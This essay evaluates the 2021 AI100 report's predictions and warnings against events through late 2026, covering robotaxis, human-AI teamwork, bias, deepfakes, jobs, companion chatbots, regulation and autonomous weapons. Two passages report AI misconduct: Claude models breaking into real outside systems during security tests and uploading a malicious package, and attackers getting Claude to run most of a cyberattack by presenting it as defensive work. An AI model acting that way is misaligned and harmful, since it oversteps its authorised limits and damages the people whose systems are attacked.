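The panel wrote that the optimistic predictions about self-driving cars from five years earlier had "failed to materialize" (SQ2, AI100's *What are the most important advances in AI?*). Driving demands exceptional safety in complicated surroundings, which had made the problem harder and more expensive than people expected. The panel noted services in Phoenix, Arizona, where the weather and roads were especially easy, and outside Beijing, where remote drivers could take over. The goal behind the failed predictions was cars that drive themselves almost everywhere, though the panel set no goal of its own here.

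By November 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, described in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, from Fortune (2026).

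Those 270 million miles are a large enough sample to compare injuries, but too small for a firm comparison of deaths. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over that distance. Still, an 82% reduction is too large to dismiss, and the safety problem the panel described looks largely solved on the streets where Waymo operates.

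On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running in cities. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

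The panel expected driverless cars to be introduced gradually, which was one of its better predictions. They have spread city by city, partly because unusual situations can be harder for them to handle than for human drivers. A person who met a line of police cars, for example, would know what it meant even without having seen that exact arrangement before.

### Working with people

The challenge the panel found most inspiring was to build machines that "cooperate and collaborate seamlessly with humans" and make decisions in line with human values. It had no test for success, and the panel saw that as part of its purpose. The report cited a result from economics that if you reward only the part of a job you can measure, people may neglect the rest, and overall performance can fall. The panel worried that AI research had made the same mistake by chasing scores on standard datasets.

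AI100 reported that human-AI teams "often do not currently outperform AI-only teams", despite the hope that people and AI, which have different strengths, would do better together than either would alone. It cited studies of criminal risk assessment, the detection of deceptive writing and the choice of antidepressants.

The best later evidence supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, which would put a typical team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. The teams did beat people working without AI, so the AI was helping the people, but adding a person often made the AI's results worse.

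Two of their examples show why. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People weren't good enough at the task to know when to overrule the AI. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. These people knew the subject well enough to judge when to take the AI's advice.

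The experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, so most of them tested AI that made a prediction, which a person could then accept or reject. The results may not carry over to an agent that writes a program while a person directs it. But they suggest that as AI gets better than people at more tasks, adding a person to check its decisions could make those decisions worse, unless the person has information that the AI lacks.

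The other half of the challenge, following human values, also remains unsolved. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

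The testers are partly to blame because they gave the models false information. But a sensible colleague who saw signs that the "simulated" company was real would have stopped to ask. Much as the panel had warned, the models were very good at breaking in, the part of the job that was easy to measure, and much worse at recognising when they shouldn't.

### A projection about social media

The panel also quoted a projection that more than 56% of the world's people would use social media by 2025, up from 48.3% in 2020. This was literally correct but far too low. *Digital 2021* (2021), a widely used statistical survey, counted 4.20 billion users in January 2021, 490 million more than a year earlier. Webbiquity's *12 Fascinating Facts About Global Internet Use in 2021* (2021) gives that as 54% of the world's population, so on this count the world had nearly reached the 2025 figure eight months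 before the panel published it.

By October 2025 the same series of surveys counted 5.66 billion users, nearly 69% of the world's population. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveys count accounts that appear to belong to different people, and some people have several. But about 18% of those accounts would have to be duplicates or fakes to bring the share down to 56%. The projection most likely underestimated how quickly social media would grow, especially during the pandemic.

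| Goal or expectation | Test for success | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Gold score, contestants' time, machine-checkable proofs | Gold with prose proofs in July 2025; formal systems fell short on time or score | Reached on easier terms; strict terms almost certainly within reach |
| Mathematical discovery | New conjectures, with proofs people can understand | Local smoothing proved in October 2026, Riemann hypothesis in November | Reached for proofs; less clear for conjectures |
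| Usual Turing test | People mistake the machine for a human | GPT-4.5 chosen as the human 73% of the time in 2025 | Reached in short conversations |
| The panel's Turing test | Fluent conversation without deception | Over a billion monthly users of AI tools by October 2025 | Largely reached; long-term teamwork is not |
| AI Scientist, by 2050 | Nobel-level discoveries by a system that runs its own research | Major proofs in 2026, but weak judgement in open-ended research | Partly reached |
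| RoboCup, by 2050 | Robots beat the World Cup champions | Robots succeeded in 12% of real household tasks in 2026 | Far off |
| Self-driving cars | Safe driving almost everywhere | Half a million Waymo rides a week, but freeway service paused in November 2026 | Reached in some cities |
| Working with people | None set | Teams did worse on average than the better partner alone; models broke into real systems in 2026 | Open |
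| Social media use, by 2025 | Over 56% of people | Nearly 69% by October 2025, with some double counting | Correct, but too low |

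## How well did it foresee the dangers and social effects?

The panel was right about most of the harms it discussed, and some of them grew after 2021. Its biggest mistake was writing so little about AI as a tool for cyberattacks and about systems that act against their makers' intentions. Its caution about jobs has held up for the economy as a whole, though possibly not for young workers.

### Decisions that look neutral

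The answer on dangers (SQ10) is largely about people trusting AI too much. The AI100 panel argued that the public may accept an automated decision as objective even when the data behind it reflect past discrimination. An audit of one tool for screening job applicants found that the factors it linked most strongly with good performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. In court, people might treat a defendant's estimated chance of reoffending as nearly certain.

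The panel's best example came from American healthcare. Optum, a health-services company, had an algorithm that picked out patients who might benefit from extra care. Its designers left out race, but they had the algorithm predict each patient's future cost as a stand-in for illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same medical needs, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, because the algorithm was predicting cost rather than illness.

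In its answer on public decisions (WQ1), the panel pays close attention to "problem formalization", deciding exactly what a system should predict. A housing agency could define need as the chance that someone will require public assistance or will become homeless again, and the two definitions can favour different people. The panel also criticised agencies that install a ready-made system without considering local conditions.

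An experiment in Amsterdam later gave a fair test of the panel's doubts about technical fixes for bias. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city developed software to flag welfare applications for investigation, taking most of the precautions that experts recommend. The first model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality too often, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

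Amsterdam's technical fix didn't last, even though the city had money, expertise and good intentions. One failed pilot doesn't prove that fair welfare software is impossible. The city consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, as the panel would have wanted, but it went ahead over the council's objections and later stopped the project because of the measurements.

### Disinformation

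The panel feared that deepfakes, and bots that fake a consensus, could make AI "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". In a clear case from January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden won the primary easily. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who made it in about 20 minutes for about a dollar. The US communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

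Deepfakes were as cheap and convincing as the panel expected, but their effect on elections has been harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The panel said less about AI persuading people in conversation, which may turn out to matter more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

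More broadly, the panel worried that people would lose any shared sense of what is real. Its 2026 successor agreed, and Smith lists among that panel's conclusions that AI has ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy.

### The dangers it barely mentioned

SQ10, the chapter on dangers, has only two sentences about losing control of AI. The panel said that the implications become more concerning as systems grow more capable, and it noted research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong. The comments on the 2016 report include another short note on the subject. This brevity is odd, because the panel's favourite grand challenge was to build machines that respect human values. It presented success as inspiring but said little about what failure would mean. Cyberattacks come up only as something AI can help to detect,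 and the chapter on dangers doesn't mention biological weapons.

The panel wrote in its answer on public opinion (SQ6) that public understanding was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

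The statement shows that many experts took the fear seriously, but not that they were right. Members of the 2021 panel disagreed with each other. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which called for urgent preparation, while Melanie Mitchell argued in a 2023 public debate that AI does not pose an existential threat.

Later events are better evidence than signatures. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got the model to carry out 80% to 90% of the operation by passing it off as defensive security work, and they succeeded in a small number of cases. In the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, by contrast, nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. Biology is a more speculative case. Anthropic added safeguards to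 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices to make weapons.

None of this comes close to extinction, but it does support the 2026 panel's more modest finding that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and that cybersecurity has become a major one. AI100's leaders had changed their emphasis well before that. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten priorities, the last of which covers AI-designed pathogens and an irrevocable loss of human control. It still includes disinformation, fairness and jobs, and adds psychological dependence on AI companions.

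There is a decent case for the panel's focus on present harms. In 2021 flawed software was already affecting who got medical care, jobs and benefits, and policymakers could do something about it. These problems haven't gone away. Stanford HAI counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, although wider use and more press attention would push that number up in any case. Work on present harms also helps with later ones, because a hospital that can't tell when its current software is wrong is unlikely to notice when a more capable system goes wrong.

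But the panel didn't have to choose, because an 82-page report had room for a few pages on misuse and control, and the material was available. Brundage and colleagues had warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and easier to carry out at scale. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, appeared in the same month as the panel's report and covered both automated cyberattacks and the control of AI systems. Safety research and legislation take years, so a field that waits until people are harmed will start late. In a report meant to last five years, that argument for covering future dangers is the stronger one.

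### What the public thinks

The panel did better on the public's everyday worries. It said concerns about jobs, inequality, discrimination and manipulation were overtaking fears of robots, and these concerns are now widespread. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Only 23% of the US public sees AI's effect on the labour market as positive, according to *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2026). Experts are more hopeful about most things but, like the public, they expect AI to hurt elections and personal relationships, according to *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (The Next Web).

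The panel also wanted researchers to move from educating the public to involving it in decisions. That hasn't happened on any large scale, and the 2026 panel found that the public has had little say in how AI is developed. Constantin reports that when US voters were asked about AI data centres in November 2026, they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Work and inequality

The panel concluded that AI had so far had very little effect on the economy (SQ11). If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale in the 2010s, output per worker should have risen quickly, but it grew exceptionally slowly. In early 2020 the share of Americans of prime working age who had a job was at its highest since 2001. Most of the rise in inequality had also come before businesses made much use of AI.

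The panel pointed out that AI's economic effects might take time to appear, since electricity and early computers took decades to show up in economic statistics. It also warned that a firm might use AI to shift income from workers to owners without producing any more, which could raise inequality without changing productivity figures. The remaining jobs might mostly be badly paid service work. The panel saw no evidence of either effect yet.

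The 2021 panel put global corporate investment in AI at $68 billion in 2020. By 2025, investment in the United States alone had reached $285.88 billion, according to Stanford HAI. But the 2026 panel, according to Constantin, found no effect from AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

The absence of a visible effect on the economy rules out a transformation of the whole economy by 2026, but it doesn't rule out large changes in particular jobs. If AI made a tenth of all the work in an economy 10% cheaper, the total saving would be 1% of output (0.1 × 0.1). Over five years, that is about 0.2% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

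MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) repeats Stanford's summary that disruption of the workforce has "moved from prediction to reality", starting with young workers. The research is less settled. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used ADP payroll records and found employment losses mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people with them.

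Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. A general slump can't easily explain a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, unless the exposed ones were more vulnerable to it. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

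The panel's view that large-scale disruption would take many years therefore still holds, though young people may be an early exception. Its warning about unequal gains looks right, at least for investors. The 2026 panel found that the chip designer Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025.

### Care

In its answer on care (WQ2), the panel wrote that AI "should aim to supplement or augment existing caring relationships, not replace them". It allowed some exceptions, such as for a patient who might prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet because a machine doesn't judge. The general argument came from the ethicist Nel Noddings, for whom care is a relationship that takes time, commitment and attention. A robot can perform the tasks, but the panel thought its displays of affection would be illusory and possibly manipulative. In the notes on the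 2016 report, the panel observed that people are "relatively easily taken in by the trappings of sociality".

That remark was prescient, although the panel was thinking mainly of elderly people, robots and home sensors. The problem appeared first among teenagers with phones. Character.AI let users talk to invented personalities, and in February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. His mother sued that October, and other families also sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

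Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It's not clear how much the lawsuits contributed. The panel had asked who controls the intimate data that care robots collect, and the bankruptcy raised the same question about users' chats. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the states objected to the company treating private conversations as something to sell.

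The problem extends beyond companion apps. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more US states did so in October. The complaints, described by Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Courts have yet to decide these claims, and lawsuits can't show how often chatbots do harm or how many people they help.

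There is good evidence that chatbots can help people with mental-health problems. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, with 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average, far more than in a group still waiting for access. But clinicians had helped to design Therabot, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. This oversight was close to the panel's recommendation that regulators approve care technologies before they reach the market. Companion apps mostly avoided that kind of scrutiny because their makers sold them as entertainment.

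### Regulation

In 2021 few countries had rules specifically for AI. The panel wrote in its answer on government (SQ7) that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly", and the European Union's AI Act is a good example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The Act follows the risk-based approach that the panel described, with bans on a few practices, strict duties for high-risk uses and lighter rules for the rest.

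The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). High-risk uses include hiring, credit and access to public benefits, the decisions the panel worried about most. Europe will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposing rules for these uses to applying them. It can move faster on a narrow problem. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, starting in December 2026.

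The panel also criticised talk of an AI "race" between the United States and China, because it makes cooperation harder to imagine. Such talk has since grown. The 2026 panel found that governance was fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security, with little international consensus.

### Autonomous weapons

The panel defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Navies had used limited versions for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Governments had been discussing the subject at the United Nations since 2013. Many smaller countries wanted a ban, while the United States, Russia and others argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The panel didn't take a side, though it thought armed forces would inevitably use AI more.

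The 2026 panel called military AI a transformative force in active conflicts. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones that no operator could control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and they had identified some near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes this as the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The panel had listed accountability among its concerns about autonomous drones, and it is hard to say who is answerable for this drone's error.

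On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. The agreement is progress after 13 years of talks, but autonomous weapons already exist.

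### Industry's dominance

In its answer on universities and companies (SQ8), the panel warned that academics could no longer afford to take part in some kinds of research. Its example was a language project that trained nearly 4,800 models. The project cost $103,000 to $350,000, or only about $21 to $73 per model, but the panel thought it would be impossible for most academic researchers.

These sums are small by today's standards. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing for GPT-4 alone cost $78 million, more than 200 times the upper estimate for the whole project. In 2026 Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), though much of that pays for things other than training models. The panel had put all US private spending on AI at just over $80 billion.

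The panel was right about the direction but greatly underestimated the scale. It was also partly wrong about the cause. In SQ11 it discussed the worry that companies would gain market power by hoarding data, but the cost of chips and data centres has proved at least as great a barrier. The 2026 panel found frontier development concentrated among a few American and Chinese organisations.

One of the panel's remedies, that companies share trained models, has worked fairly well. Academics can now download capable models from developers such as Meta and DeepSeek and study them directly, but they have much less access to the best ones. MediaWell reports that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, which makes it harder for outsiders to do the research on social effects that the panel wanted universities and companies to share.
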